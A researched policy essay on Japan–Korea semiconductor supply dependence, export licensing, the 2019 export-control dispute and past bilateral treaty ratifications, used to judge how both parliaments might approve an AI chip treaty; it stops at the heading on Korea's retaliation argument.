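# Japan–Korea chip supply distrust since 2019 and the ratification of an AI treaty

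## The chip supply chain, export licences and treaty approval in brief

Japan and South Korea are both US allies, and both make products that AI chip makers cannot easily get elsewhere. Japanese firms supply much of the material and some of the machinery used in chip factories. Korean firms supply most of the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. In July 2019, Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals that Korean chip and display makers buy. Korea retaliated, and the two governments did not undo their measures until 2023.

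An international treaty limiting AI chips, or setting rules on who may have them, would have trouble working if either Japan or Korea stayed out, so Japan's parliament (the Diet) and Korea's (the National Assembly) might both have to approve the same text. Each would have some reason to doubt that the other country would comply. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether that doubt would lead each parliament to make its approval depend on the other's, and no such treaty exists to test it. Any answer is therefore an inference from how the two countries have handled each other's supplies and approved treaties in the past.

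### What Japan and Korea each supply

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. The factory then shines light through a photomask, a plate that holds the drawing of one layer of the circuit, to transfer the drawing to the resist. Mizuho Bank, in a 2023 paper on Japan's resist makers, describes chipmaking as this transfer repeated over and over. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that print with it.

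Japanese firms make much of what a chip factory uses alongside ASML's machine. The best official figures come from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also issues Japan's export licences. METI's *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の今後の方向性* (2025), a summary of the country's chip and digital strategy, puts Japanese firms at about 78 percent of world photoresist sales and about 53 percent of silicon wafer sales in 2023. The share is higher for the resist that EUV printing needs. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* cites the market research firm QYResearch for a figure of about 90 percent, split among Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical. TrendForce (2025), citing a Commercial Times report, gives 95 percent. These are second-hand press figures, but at either level a factory printing with EUV has very few alternative suppliers.

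Japanese firms also lead the markets for some less well-known items. Hoya leads in EUV mask blanks, the unpatterned plates that become photomasks. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using industry data from around 2021, found that two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Screen, made 96 percent of the tools that coat wafers with resist. Japan also supplied 53 percent of advanced photomasks. METI's figures for 2023 give Tokyo Electron alone about 85 percent of the coating-tool market.

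METI is rather gloomy about Japan's position because the country's large shares tend to be in small markets. Coating tools brought in about 418 billion yen worldwide in 2023, compared with about 3.6 trillion for lithography machines. Across all chipmaking equipment, Japanese firms had 28 percent of the market, behind American firms at 37 percent. This is a fair complaint for an industrial planner, but it matters less to a treaty negotiator, whose leverage depends on whether the buyer has another supplier. A coating tool costs little compared with an EUV machine, but the EUV machine is useless without it.

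Korea's part of the chain is memory. An AI processor can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips, the standard working memory of computers, with many connections between them. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), the Korean firms SK hynix and Samsung had 50 percent and 33 percent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026. The American firm Micron had nearly all the rest.

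METI's December 2025 summary, based on interviews with companies, gives a different split: SK hynix 57 percent, Micron 35 and Samsung only 8. That would put the Korean total at 65 percent, whereas Counterpoint Research estimates about 79 percent through the second half of 2025. The gap is too large to treat either total as precise, but both put Korean firms well over half.

The two firms' combined share of the overall DRAM market fell from 72 to 63 percent in the year to mid-2026, while that of CXMT, a Chinese maker, rose from 4 to 10 percent. There is no sign of a similar shift in HBM, where Counterpoint Research lists no Chinese supplier. Samsung is also one of the few companies able to make the most advanced processors, although METI puts its share of contract chipmaking at only 7 percent, against 65.5 percent for Taiwan's TSMC.

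*Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025) recounts that Japan made roughly 80 percent of the world's DRAM in 1987. A 1986 agreement with the United States had set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips, and the yen had risen steeply. Korean firms undercut those prices, and by 1998 Korea had passed Japan. Japan's materials makers did much better than its chipmakers. A government-backed EUV project at Tsukuba failed to produce a Japanese rival to ASML because Canon and Nikon both pulled out, but it helped Japanese makers of masks, resist and wafers become the suppliers they are now. Korean memory factories buy from these suppliers.

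Japan can slow a Korean factory directly by withholding the inputs it sells. Korea has little to withhold from Japan's materials firms except its own purchases (METI puts Korean companies' share of the equipment market at 3 percent). But either country could seriously harm a third party that wanted to build AI chips, Japan by withholding photoresist and Korea by withholding HBM.

Two cautions apply to all these shares. First, METI sorts companies by headquarters, whereas export licences depend on where the goods leave from. Micron, for example, is American, but the advanced DRAM it makes in Hiroshima with Japanese subsidies is exported under Japanese rules. Second, Japan and Korea together do not control AI chips, because American firms lead in design and TSMC leads in manufacture. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International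 Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan along with Japan and Korea as holders of key chokepoints, meaning steps that a chipmaker cannot avoid. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States cannot slow China's progress by much without the allies that make memory and chipmaking equipment. The same argument applies to a treaty, which would have a large gap if it left out either Japan or Korea.

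### The three materials of 2019

In 2019 Japan singled out three chemicals: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. Photoresist carries the circuit pattern. Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to etch away material where the pattern requires it and to clean the silicon. Fluorinated polyimide does not go into AI chips; manufacturers use it for displays, especially flexible smartphone displays. The dispute therefore affected AI hardware through two of the three materials, though hardly anyone in 2019 thought of it as a dispute about AI.

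All three also have military uses, which is why Japan required a licence for them long before 2019. *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls*, a July 2019 commentary by Takayama published by the Japan Institute of International Affairs, sets out the legal basis. Hydrogen fluoride is used to make the nerve agent sarin, and it is on the list of the Australia Group, through which member states coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Resist and fluorinated polyimide are on the dual-use list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group for conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses. In 2019, Japan changed the kind of licence an exporter needed.

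### How export licences work

Export controls depend on what the goods are, and on who will use them and for what. Under list controls, an exporter needs a licence for any item on the list, whoever the customer is. Most countries copy their lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Australia Group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. They can also add their own items, as Japan did in 2023 when it used a 1949 foreign trade law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

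Catch-all controls cover goods that are on no control list but might still be used in a weapons programme. Under the Japanese rules that Takayama describes, an exporter of unlisted goods must apply for a licence if it knows that the buyer will use them for weapons, or if METI tells it to apply. The second condition gives the ministry a lot of discretion, because a firm may need a licence even if it doesn't suspect its customer.

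Listed goods need one of two main types of licence. A bulk licence covers many shipments, in principle for three years, so a firm with regular customers rarely has to deal with licensing. An individual licence covers one contract, and the exporter must file documents on the product and its end user, then wait for a review. Takayama put the maximum review at 90 days and guessed that 40 to 50 would be enough if there was no security concern. METI would refuse a licence only if it saw a risk of military use or unauthorised resale to a third country.

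The white list is the set of trusted destinations that a country exempts from its strictest checks. To get on Japan's list, a state had to belong to the main treaties against weapons of mass destruction, take part in all the export control clubs and run its own catch-all controls. Exports to listed states were exempt from Japan's catch-all rules. In 2019 the list had 27 members. Korea, which had joined in 2004, was the only one in Asia. Japan renamed the list "Group A" later in 2019.

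Takayama defended the Japanese measures mainly by arguing that an individual licence is not an embargo. He was right on the law, because goods still flow once the ministry approves them and a country off the white list can still buy. But his argument leaves out the effect on the buyer. Individual licences make a Korean factory depend on a foreign ministry's view of each contract as well as on its supplier, which gives the ministry the power to delay shipments even if it never uses it. The factory may wait up to three months for approval, with no sure way to tell a careful review from a deliberate delay.

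A ministry can also use this power quickly. Japan's new rule on the three materials took effect three days after METI announced it. International lists change more slowly. According to CSIS, a new entry on the Wassenaar list needs the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. Buyers elsewhere have noticed how fast a national rule can change. In December 2025, after remarks by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had strained relations with China, rumours spread that Tokyo had tightened photoresist exports to Chinese chipmakers. TrendForce reported them as rumours. People found the story believable, which suggests that the trade now sees photoresist as something Tokyo might restrict in a dispute.

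Korea has a similar licensing system, which METI's counterpart, the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy (MOTIE), ran during the dispute. Both governments can also restrict sales to particular foreign companies, though CSIS found their powers narrower than those of the United States. Japan's list of restricted companies covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or to certain military uses.

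### From signature to entry into force

Negotiators settle a treaty's text, and a minister or ambassador signs it. Signing an important treaty normally signals only an intention to join, although a state that has signed should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The government then submits the text to parliament if the constitution requires a vote on that type of treaty, as the Japanese and Korean constitutions do for many treaties. Parliamentary approval allows the government to ratify but does not itself bind the state. Governments ratify a treaty between two states by exchanging signed instruments. For a treaty among many states, each government deposits its instrument with a depositary, a state or organisation that keeps the record. The treaty may still not take effect immediately, because its entry-into-force clause sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify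 before it binds any of them. One state can wait for another at almost every stage. Its parliament can postpone the vote or give conditional approval, which takes effect or lets the government ratify only once the other state has acted. Its government can hold back the instrument even after parliament has approved the treaty. Negotiators can also draft the entry-into-force clause so that the treaty binds neither state until both have ratified.

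No binding AI treaty covers chips today. National licensing laws govern them, and governments sometimes coordinate those laws. The closest thing to an international agreement is a reported 2023 deal between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Dutch and Japanese governments each implemented it through their own export rules. Park notes that the decision was controversial in Tokyo, where some policymakers and business leaders feared Chinese retaliation and the loss of Chinese customers. Korea was not part of the deal.

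## Treaties Japan and Korea both had to approve, 1965 to 2016

Several treaties have needed approval from both Japan and Korea, usually while many people in at least one country distrusted the other. If distrust makes one parliament wait for the other, the approval dates should show some sign of it. The table gives the month of each parliament's vote for the first two agreements and the month of each government's ratification for the next two.

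| Agreement | Korea | Japan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation treaty and claims agreement (1965) | August 1965 | December 1965 | 4 months |
| Continental shelf agreement (1974) | December 1974 | June 1977 | 30 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | April 1975 | June 1976 | 14 months |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | January 1996 | June 1996 | 5 months |
| GSOMIA, on military intelligence (2016) | No vote | No vote | None |

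Korea acted first on all four treaties that went to a vote, so the National Assembly did not wait for the Diet to approve any of them. Japan's delays after Korea acted cannot have been a wait for the Assembly's approval, but they might still have come from doubts about how Korea would behave. The reasons for the delays therefore matter more than the order of approval.

Korea's quick approvals of 1974 and 1975 show what Park Chung Hee wanted, but they are poor evidence of how a freely elected Assembly would treat a treaty that also bound Japan. Park, a general who had seized power in 1961, governed until 1979. His party held a majority in the Assembly of 1965, and from 1972 his constitution let him nominate a third of the members.

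### The 1965 treaty and the claims agreement

Japan ruled Korea as a colony from 1910 to 1945, and the two countries had no diplomatic relations for the next twenty years. On 22 June 1965 their foreign ministers signed a Treaty on Basic Relations in Tokyo, along with separate agreements on issues including fisheries, property claims and the status of Koreans living in Japan. The leaders toasted the signing while police in Seoul fired tear gas at thousands of opponents, according to The Japan Times' *Signing of 1965 normalization treaty sparked sharp contrast in reactions* (2015), which draws on the newspaper's archive.

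The protests continued through the summer. Nearly all Korean colleges and universities closed until 20 August, according to the U.S. Department of State's *365. Editorial Note*, part of its published diplomatic records. When they reopened, students marched again, and police and sometimes soldiers broke up the marches.

The Korean government had enough votes to approve the treaty, since its party held 110 of the Assembly's 175 seats and the opposition People's Party held the other 65. The U.S. Department of State's *366. Editorial Note* reports that American officials meeting on 12 August saw a mass resignation as the main danger. If all 65 opposition members resigned together, Korea would have to hold an election before the Assembly could consider the treaty. Some did resign, but the governing party approved the treaty that month with the opposition absent.

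The Diet did not approve the treaty until December. According to the State Department, Japan's Socialist Party objected mainly to the way the ruling Liberal Democratic Party pushed the package through both houses, and much less to the treaty itself. Oda, a Japanese international lawyer, writes that the opposition did not think Japan should choose one half of a divided Korea as its friend. Oda's account seems more likely to be complete. The treaty recognises the government in Seoul as the only lawful one in Korea, on terms taken from a 1948 UN resolution, and a party that wanted dealings with both Koreas would have objected to that however the government handled the vote.

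Distrust of Japan was strong in Korea, where, according to Oda, many people suspected that normal relations would bring back Japanese economic and political domination. These people wanted to defeat the treaty. Requiring Japan to approve it first would not have addressed their objection, because they feared what would happen once the treaty took effect. Conditional approval suits people who want a treaty but fear that the other side will stay out.

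The treaty took effect only when the two governments exchanged their instruments of ratification in Seoul on 18 December. Korea had voted to approve it four months earlier, but would not have been bound if Japan's Diet had rejected it.

The 1965 claims agreement caused lasting trouble. Japan promised Korea 300 million dollars in grants and 200 million in loans, and the two states declared the claims between themselves and their nationals settled "completely and finally". Japan has always read this as covering individuals, including forced labourers and the "comfort women" whom the Japanese military held in its brothels. Do (2015) explains that, in the Japanese view, the governments settled the claims through economic cooperation. In a survey that the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo published in June 2015, 89 percent of respondents thought Japan should change its position on wartime reparations.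 In 2018, Korea's Supreme Court ruled that the 1965 settlement did not cover the victims' individual claims, according to The Asia Business Daily.

The basic treaty is also ambiguous about the agreements by which Japan took over Korea. It calls them "already null and void", which lets Seoul maintain that they were never valid and Tokyo maintain that they lapsed later. This ambiguity made the package easier to approve in 1965, since each government could defend its own reading at home. It also meant that each could later sincerely accuse the other of breaking the settlement.

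### The continental shelf agreement of 1974

The agreement with the longest gap in the table concerns undersea oil, though nobody has found any. In 1969 an international team of geologists reported that the seabed of the East China Sea might be among the richest oil areas in the world. Japan and Korea soon claimed overlapping parts of it. Miyoshi's reassessment of joint development at sea, *国連海洋法条約体制下の共同開発の再評価* (2002), describes the deadlock. The two governments had agreed on a line midway between their coasts further north, and Japan wanted the same in the south. Korea relied on a 1969 ruling by the International Court of Justice that treated a country's continental shelf as the natural extension of its land, which would extend Korea's claim much closer to Japan. They settled by making the overlap a joint zone and leaving the boundary undecided.

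Japan and South Korea signed the joint development agreement in Seoul on 30 January 1974, during the first oil crisis. The text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement between Japan and the Republic of Korea Concerning Joint Development* (1974), gives each side's companies an equal share of whatever they extract, splits the costs equally and sets up a joint commission that must meet at least once a year. As in 1965, the treaty would not bind either state until the two exchanged instruments of ratification.

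The Assembly approved the agreement in December 1974 and Seoul then pressed the Diet to hurry, but the Diet did not approve it until June 1977. China claimed much of the same shelf and had protested repeatedly, and Japan had opened diplomatic relations with Beijing only in 1972. *1969 年以來日韓在東海油氣田的競合* (朴, 2017), a study of the two countries' dealings over East China Sea oil and gas, gives this as the main reason for the delay. It borrows a theory from the political scientist Victor Cha, who sees Japan and Korea as "quasi-allies", tied together through the United States. In his theory, each worries that its partners will fail to help it (abandonment) and that a partner will drag it into a quarrel it does not need (entrapment). The two cooperate when both feel abandoned and fall out when only one does.

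In 1974 Korea felt exposed by the thaw between Washington and Beijing, while Japan felt safer and saw Korea mostly as a source of trouble with China. Then South Vietnam fell, and President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw American troops from Korea. That alarmed Japan as well as Korea, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda argued against the withdrawal when he met Carter in March 1977. The Diet approved the agreement three months later despite China's objections.

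The timing fits well, but there is usually an American decision near any change in Japanese policy. In a footnote, 朴 also mentions problems with Diet procedure and with fitting the new idea of an exclusive economic zone into Japanese law, but sets them aside as technical. That seems too quick, because the law of the sea was moving towards zones of 200 nautical miles from the coast, which would strengthen Japan's case for a midway line and make the 1974 bargain look generous to Korea. Miyoshi reports that as late as April 1977, the Foreign Ministry official who had handled the negotiations was still explaining to a lower-house committee why Japan had accepted joint development instead of a boundary. Either way, the Diet hesitated over China and the terms, and neither account suggests that Japan held back because it expected Korea to cheat.

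The Diet took another year to pass a law putting the agreement into effect, the Act on Special Measures concerning the Development of Petroleum (1978). The governments exchanged instruments of ratification in Tokyo on 22 June 1978, three and a half years after Korea's own vote.

The halt in joint exploration after ratification is more worrying for treaty designers than the delay before it. The two countries drilled seven wells from May 1980, but Japan unilaterally stopped the joint exploration in 1986. The first exploration period had run out, so any new work needed both sides' agreement, and Japan had come to think that the 1982 law of the sea convention served it better. Apart from a joint survey in 2002 and 2003, little followed. The annual commission met in 1985 and then not again until September 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, Japan to hold rare meeting on joint resource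 exploration project* (2024). If the Assembly had made its 1974 approval conditional on the Diet's, the Diet would have met the condition in 1977, and Korea would still have had no protection against Japan's decision to stop in 1986.

The agreement may now be near its end. Either state can terminate it in June 2028, when its first fifty years end, or at any time after that, by giving three years' written notice. Either could therefore give notice from 22 June 2025, as The Korea Times (2025) reported that day. Under Article XXXI the agreement continues if neither state acts, though news reports tend to describe it as expiring in 2028. Unless one government has already given notice, a notice given in December 2026 would end the agreement in December 2029.

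Japan has more to gain than Korea from ending the continental shelf agreement. A boundary midway between the two countries would put at least 60 percent of the joint zone on the Japanese side by Park's estimate, and some press reports suggest Japan could claim all of it. Foreign Minister Yoko Kamikawa hinted to the Diet in February 2024 that the agreement might be renegotiated, according to Lokmat Times. Shim Sangmin, a specialist in international law at the Asan Institute in Seoul, argued in a May 2025 opinion piece in The JoongAng Ilbo, *Continental shelf agreement emerges as a new variable in Korea-Japan relations*, that Tokyo could threaten termination to extract concessions even if it never carried out the threat. He also thought Korea had some leverage, because any later boundary in the area would need its consent, and drilling without an agreed boundary would be unlawful.

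### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the closest of these cases to a treaty on AI chips, since it limits a technology with civil and military uses and requires inspections. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear plants. Korea signed in 1968 and ratified on 23 April 1975, under pressure from the United States and Canada, whose reactors and financing it needed. Japan signed in February 1970 and did not ratify until 8 June 1976.

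Japan wanted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to treat it the same as Western Europe. The European Community states already had their own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was going to rely on some of its work. Japan's nuclear industry expected to compete with West Germany's and did not want heavier inspections or more exposure of its commercial secrets. When Japan signed the treaty in 1970, it made clear that its inspection terms must be no worse than other countries', and it moved towards ratification only after the IAEA offered comparable terms in 1975. Some members of the governing party also disliked permanently giving up the option of building nuclear weapons, which slowed ratification further.

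The condition Japan set concerned Europe, although it had much clearer reason to worry about Korea's intentions. Until early 1976, Korea was trying to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium, the material for a bomb, from used reactor fuel. It dropped the purchase only under American pressure.

So Japan has made its ratification of an arms control treaty depend on the terms other countries received, though not on whether they had ratified. Korea didn't matter then because it had hardly any nuclear industry to compete with Japan's in the 1970s, but it may matter for chips because its chipmakers are now among the largest in the world. Japan could now easily demand inspections no stricter than Korea's, and Korea could make the same demand about Japan's.

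### The law of the sea and the disputed islands

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a coastal state claim an exclusive economic zone, in which it controls fishing and seabed resources, up to 200 nautical miles out. Japan and Korea are too close together for both to have a full 200-mile zone. They also dispute a pair of small islands, which Korea holds and calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. Korea ratified the convention on 29 January 1996. In February the two governments quarrelled in public over a wharf Korea was building on the islands, and Japan ratified the convention on 20 June.

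The quarrel does not seem to have delayed Japan. The convention had been in force since November 1994, so neither country needed the other to join before it could benefit. It also grants rights, and staying outside would have weakened Japan's position in any argument over the boundary. The year it joined, Japan also passed a law claiming its zone and adopting the midway line wherever that zone met a neighbour's. If anything, the dispute with Korea gave Japan a reason to hurry. A treaty limiting AI chips would create the opposite incentive, because each country would be giving something up and might prefer that the other do so first.

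Korea also acted on its distrust of Japan after joining the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. In April 2006, after Japan planned to survey waters near the disputed Dokdo/Takeshima islands, Korea used an opt-out in the convention to exempt disputes over sea boundaries from compulsory international judgment. It remained a party to the convention.

Fisheries put the Assembly under more direct strain. On 23 January 1998, with Korea in the middle of the Asian financial crisis, Japan gave notice that it was ending the 1965 fisheries agreement. 朴 calls this the harshest such step since the two countries had normalised relations. That November, Japan and Korea signed a replacement that placed the disputed islands inside a jointly managed zone but did not address who owned them. Korean opponents feared the agreement would weaken Korea's claim to the islands. They also worried about the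 seabed, where the same method of drawing boundaries would give Japan about 80 percent of the joint oil zone.

Members of Korea's democratic Assembly distrusted Japan and worried about what it might later do with the text, but the Assembly still approved the agreement in January 1999, about two months after the signing. 朴 attributes this to the financial crisis and to North Korea, which had fired a missile over Japan in August 1998 and given Tokyo and Seoul a reason to cooperate. The deadline probably mattered as well, because the old agreement would lapse a year after Japan's notice. Without a new one, Korean boats would have had no agreed access to waters they had long fished, so members who distrusted Japan could still think that having no agreement was worse.

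### GSOMIA, 2012 to 2016

Distrust clearly stopped one agreement, the General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA). It sets rules for protecting the military secrets that Japan and Korea share with each other, but does not oblige either to share any. In June 2012 President Lee Myung-bak's cabinet approved it without telling the public beforehand. The news caused an uproar in Korea, and members of Lee's own party joined the opposition in objecting. On 29 June, Seoul called off the signing less than an hour before the ceremony in Tokyo.

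Relations then got worse for other reasons. On 10 August 2012 Lee became the first Korean president to visit the disputed islands, and Okuzono, in *South Korean Judiciary Shakes Japan-South Korea Relations*, writes that relations cooled rapidly from then on. Before 2012, in his view, shared interests in security and the economy had always brought the two countries back together after a quarrel. Those interests slowly brought them together again on intelligence. After North Korea tested two nuclear devices in 2016, the governments signed GSOMIA in Seoul on 23 November, and it took effect the same day.

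Hostility to military ties with the former colonial ruler caused much of the four-year delay. The secrecy of the 2012 cabinet decision also contributed, and it is hard to say how the agreement would have fared if Lee had argued for it openly. Japan was ready to sign in 2012, so a Japanese promise to go first would not have helped.

Neither parliament ever voted on GSOMIA, the most sensitive security agreement between the two countries. Both governments treated it as an agreement they could conclude on their own authority, although Korean opposition parties wanted a say. There is therefore no record of what the Assembly or the Diet would have demanded in return for approval. The intelligence agreement also ran for only a year at a time, renewing automatically unless one side gave 90 days' notice, which allowed Seoul to threaten to end it in 2019.

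## Japan's licence change of July 2019 and the two explanations for it

A Korean court ruling reopened the argument over the 1965 claims agreement less than two years after GSOMIA took effect. Eight months later, Japan tightened its export licensing. The Japanese government said it no longer trusted Korea's handling of sensitive goods, while the Korean government said Japan was punishing Korea for the ruling. Which explanation is right affects what each parliament would have to fear from an AI treaty. If Japan was right, Korea's controls might let restricted chips leak. If Korea was right, Japan had used a security rule to press an unrelated claim and could do so again.

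### The forced-labour rulings

On 30 October 2018 Korea's Supreme Court ordered New Nippon Steel, a Japanese steelmaker, to pay 100 million won (about $84,000) to each of four Koreans whom its predecessor had forced to work during the Second World War. Lee and Lee (2019), in *Yeo Woon Taek v. New Nippon Steel Corporation*, trace the case to 1997, when two of the four sued in Japan. Courts in Osaka agreed that the steel mill had used forced labour but dismissed the claim, and Japan's Supreme Court ended that suit in 2003. Lower courts in Korea also ruled against the plaintiffs. In 2012 the Korean Supreme Court sent the case back for another hearing, refusing to recognise the Japanese judgments because they were based on the view that colonial rule had been lawful.

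The court split 11 to 2 in its 2018 ruling. The majority held that the 1965 agreement settled debts and property claims left over from the end of Japanese rule. The plaintiffs wanted damages for what they had suffered under colonial rule, not unpaid wages. The court considered that rule illegal, but the negotiators of 1965 had left the question of its legality open.

Japan replied the same day. In *Regarding the Decision by the Supreme Court of the Republic of Korea*, Foreign Minister Kono (2018) called the ruling a clear breach of the agreement, demanded that Korea put it right, and warned that Japan would otherwise consider "all possible options" and take "resolute actions". The Korean court soon ruled against a second company, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. At the end of December the steelworkers' lawyers asked a district court to seize New Nippon Steel's shares in a Korean joint venture,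 worth about 11 billion won. The court agreed, but the lawyers did not yet ask for the shares to be sold. Japan sought consultations and then arbitration under the 1965 agreement, and Korea refused.

Japan had a serious legal argument. Kono (2019), in *The Real Issue Between Japan and Korea Is Trust*, points out that Korea's list of claims in the 1965 talks included both wages and compensation for requisitioned workers. Japan had offered to pay individuals, he writes, but Korean negotiators wanted the money to go to the state, which would distribute it. Kono takes a 2005 Korean government review as an admission that the Japanese grants covered the workers' suffering, while Lee and Lee quote its finding that the agreement did not settle claims over inhumane acts by the Japanese state.

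The two countries' courts disagree less than the ministers' statements suggest. In 2007 Japan's Supreme Court ruled against a group of Chinese forced labourers, but held that a state's waiver of claims does not extinguish an individual's right. The practical disagreement is over whether a victim can still enforce that right in court.

Kono complained more broadly that no agreement is safe if one country's domestic circumstances can undo it. A Diet member who shared this view would have little reason to wait for the National Assembly to approve an AI treaty first, because Korea had ratified the 1965 agreement on time and the dispute arose from a court ruling two generations later.

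### What METI changed

METI announced its measures on Monday 1 July 2019, two days after a summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies ended in Osaka. From Thursday 4 July, exporters needed an individual licence to send any of the three materials to Korea. The rule also covered the technology for making them, including technology that a firm passes on when it exports manufacturing equipment. Exporters now had to apply to METI's head office in Tokyo instead of regional offices, according to Baker McKenzie's advice to clients, *Additional restrictions added to METI's licensing policies and procedures* (2019).

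On the same day, METI invited public comments on removing Korea from the white list. The cabinet approved the removal on 2 August, and it took effect on 28 August. The Tokyo trade lawyers Hashimoto and Morita write in *Japan to tighten export restrictions to Korea* that Japan had never removed a country from the list before. METI also replaced the list with four groups, A to D, and put Korea in Group B with other members of the export control regimes.

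Korea's removal from the white list was less drastic than it sounded. CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019), a guide from a non-governmental Japanese export control body, explains that Japan has several kinds of bulk licence. Firms with fairly simple internal checks can get a "general" licence, but only for white-list countries. A "special general" licence is for firms that METI has vetted more strictly, and it also covers other members of the export control regimes. A "special" bulk licence covers regular sales to a known customer. Exporters to Korea lost only the general licence, and large companies would normally have held one of the stricter ones already.

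Korea's removal also brought in catch-all controls. Korean officials feared that METI would use them to demand individual licences for key goods from 159 industries. METI did not do so. When the government published the order on 7 August, CISTEC (2019) noted that no items had been added to the original three.

METI treated the three materials more harshly by withdrawing their bulk licences. The change applied only to the grades on international control lists. For photoresist, these were advanced types such as those for EUV printing, and factories could still buy older resist without a licence. The hydrogen fluoride used in chipmaking is so pure that most of it was on the list. Exporters had to file the contract and a certificate in which the buyer promised not to use the material for military purposes or pass it on without consent. Officials then checked matters such as how the buyer managed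 its stock and whether the distribution route looked suspicious. One licence could cover many shipments under the same contract, but it normally lasted only six months.

### How long the licences took

Nobody outside METI knew in July how long approval would take. A ministry official told Associated Press (2019) that the change would delay approvals by 90 days on average. CISTEC described 90 days as a standard processing period under administrative law and said many reviews would take less time.

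METI announced the first individual licence on 8 August, 35 days after the new rule began. CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan’s Application of Export Controls* (2019) gives the position on 1 November:

| Material | Licences granted | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist for EUV printing | 3 | About 30 to 40 days |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Number not given | About 15 days |
| Hydrogen fluoride gas | 2 | About 50 to 90 days |
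| Liquid hydrogen fluoride | None yet | Still under review |

Approval took slightly less time for photoresist than the 40 to 50 days Takayama had estimated, and longer for hydrogen fluoride. The polyimide figure is misleading because Korean buyers had not needed the controlled type before mid-September, so METI had no applications to consider until then. Almost four months after the change, chipmakers had still not received a licence for liquid hydrogen fluoride. CISTEC said that the reviewers were being careful about a material that had caused concern before, and that approval was only a matter of time.

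On 20 December METI partly relaxed the rule for photoresist, allowing exporters to get bulk licences again for sales to Korean customers with whom they traded regularly. Hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide still needed individual licences. The change came four days after METI and MOTIE held their first formal dialogue on export controls since 2016, and four days before Prime Minister Shinzo Abe met President Moon Jae-in in Chengdu. It could have been a result of better technical contacts or a gesture before the summit, and the dates fit either explanation.

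### Japan's case: export-control management

Japan had simplified its procedures for Korea in 2004 as a voluntary concession. Raja (2019), in *Korea brings complaint over Japan's export controls to General Council*, reports that Japan defended the 2019 change to other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) by arguing that it had granted the concession despite problems with Korea's controls, because it believed Korea meant to improve them. The two ministries were supposed to keep discussing those controls, but according to The Phnom Penh Post, regular talks between senior officials stopped after June 2016. Kono wrote that Japan had repeatedly asked to resume them. If a licensing ministry cannot find out how a partner handles re-exports, it has an ordinary reason to examine each sale itself.

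Japanese officials also considered Korea's catch-all controls weak, especially for goods with conventional military uses. In a rebuttal of 28 August, METI cited "limitations" in Korea's system and in how Korea ran it. Some Japanese specialists had a better opinion of the system. CISTEC's guide notes that Korea, unlike Japan, applied catch-all controls even to countries on its own white list. In September 2019 an article in CISTEC's journal called Korea's rules easy to understand and praised its online licensing system. The stronger part of Japan's case concerns how Korea enforced its rules and what happened to actual goods.

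CISTEC's November paper makes that case more fully than METI ever did. It cites a July 2019 report in the Nikkei newspaper, based on explanations from MOTIE and a Korean trade association, that Korean chipmakers were sending some of their Japanese hydrogen fluoride to their own factories in China. Trade statistics are consistent with the report. In 2018 Japan shipped about 36,800 tons to Korea, and Korea shipped about 4,000 tons to the two Chinese provinces where Korean companies had plants. The Korean authorities had licensed these shipments, but a Japanese licence for use in Korea does not allow use in China, even by the same company. If this is what METI meant by "inappropriate" cases, it had a real complaint and individual licences were a sensible remedy, although a chipmaker supplying its own factory is much less serious than someone supplying a nerve agent programme.

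The paper also discusses 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods that the Korean government had detected since 2015 and reported to lawmakers. The annual number had roughly tripled in three years. About half the cases involved goods with a possible use in chemical or biological weapons, and the destinations included Iran and Syria. Two shipments were of hydrofluoric acid, one to Vietnam and one to the United Arab Emirates. CISTEC treats the list as a sign of weak control, but it is also a sign of enforcement, because Korea caught these exporters itself. CISTEC's criticism of Korea for not publishing the offenders' names is stronger, because without them foreign suppliers could not know whom to avoid.

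A discrepancy in customs figures is less persuasive. Korean records showed 39,650 kilograms of etching gas going to Japan, while Japanese records showed 120 kilograms arriving. Korean officials explained that buyers had returned defective hydrogen fluoride. An opposition member of the National Assembly reasonably wanted an investigation, but CISTEC has no evidence that any of the gas went somewhere dangerous.

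Japan could also argue that its restrictions were limited. On 2 August, METI promised to approve any sale of the three materials that it could confirm as genuine civilian trade, and it later granted licences. For other listed goods, Korea kept better terms than most countries outside Group A. CISTEC also counters Korea's complaint by quoting Korea's own MOTIE, which acknowledged in October that it had no reports of actual damage to production.

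### Korea's case: retaliation

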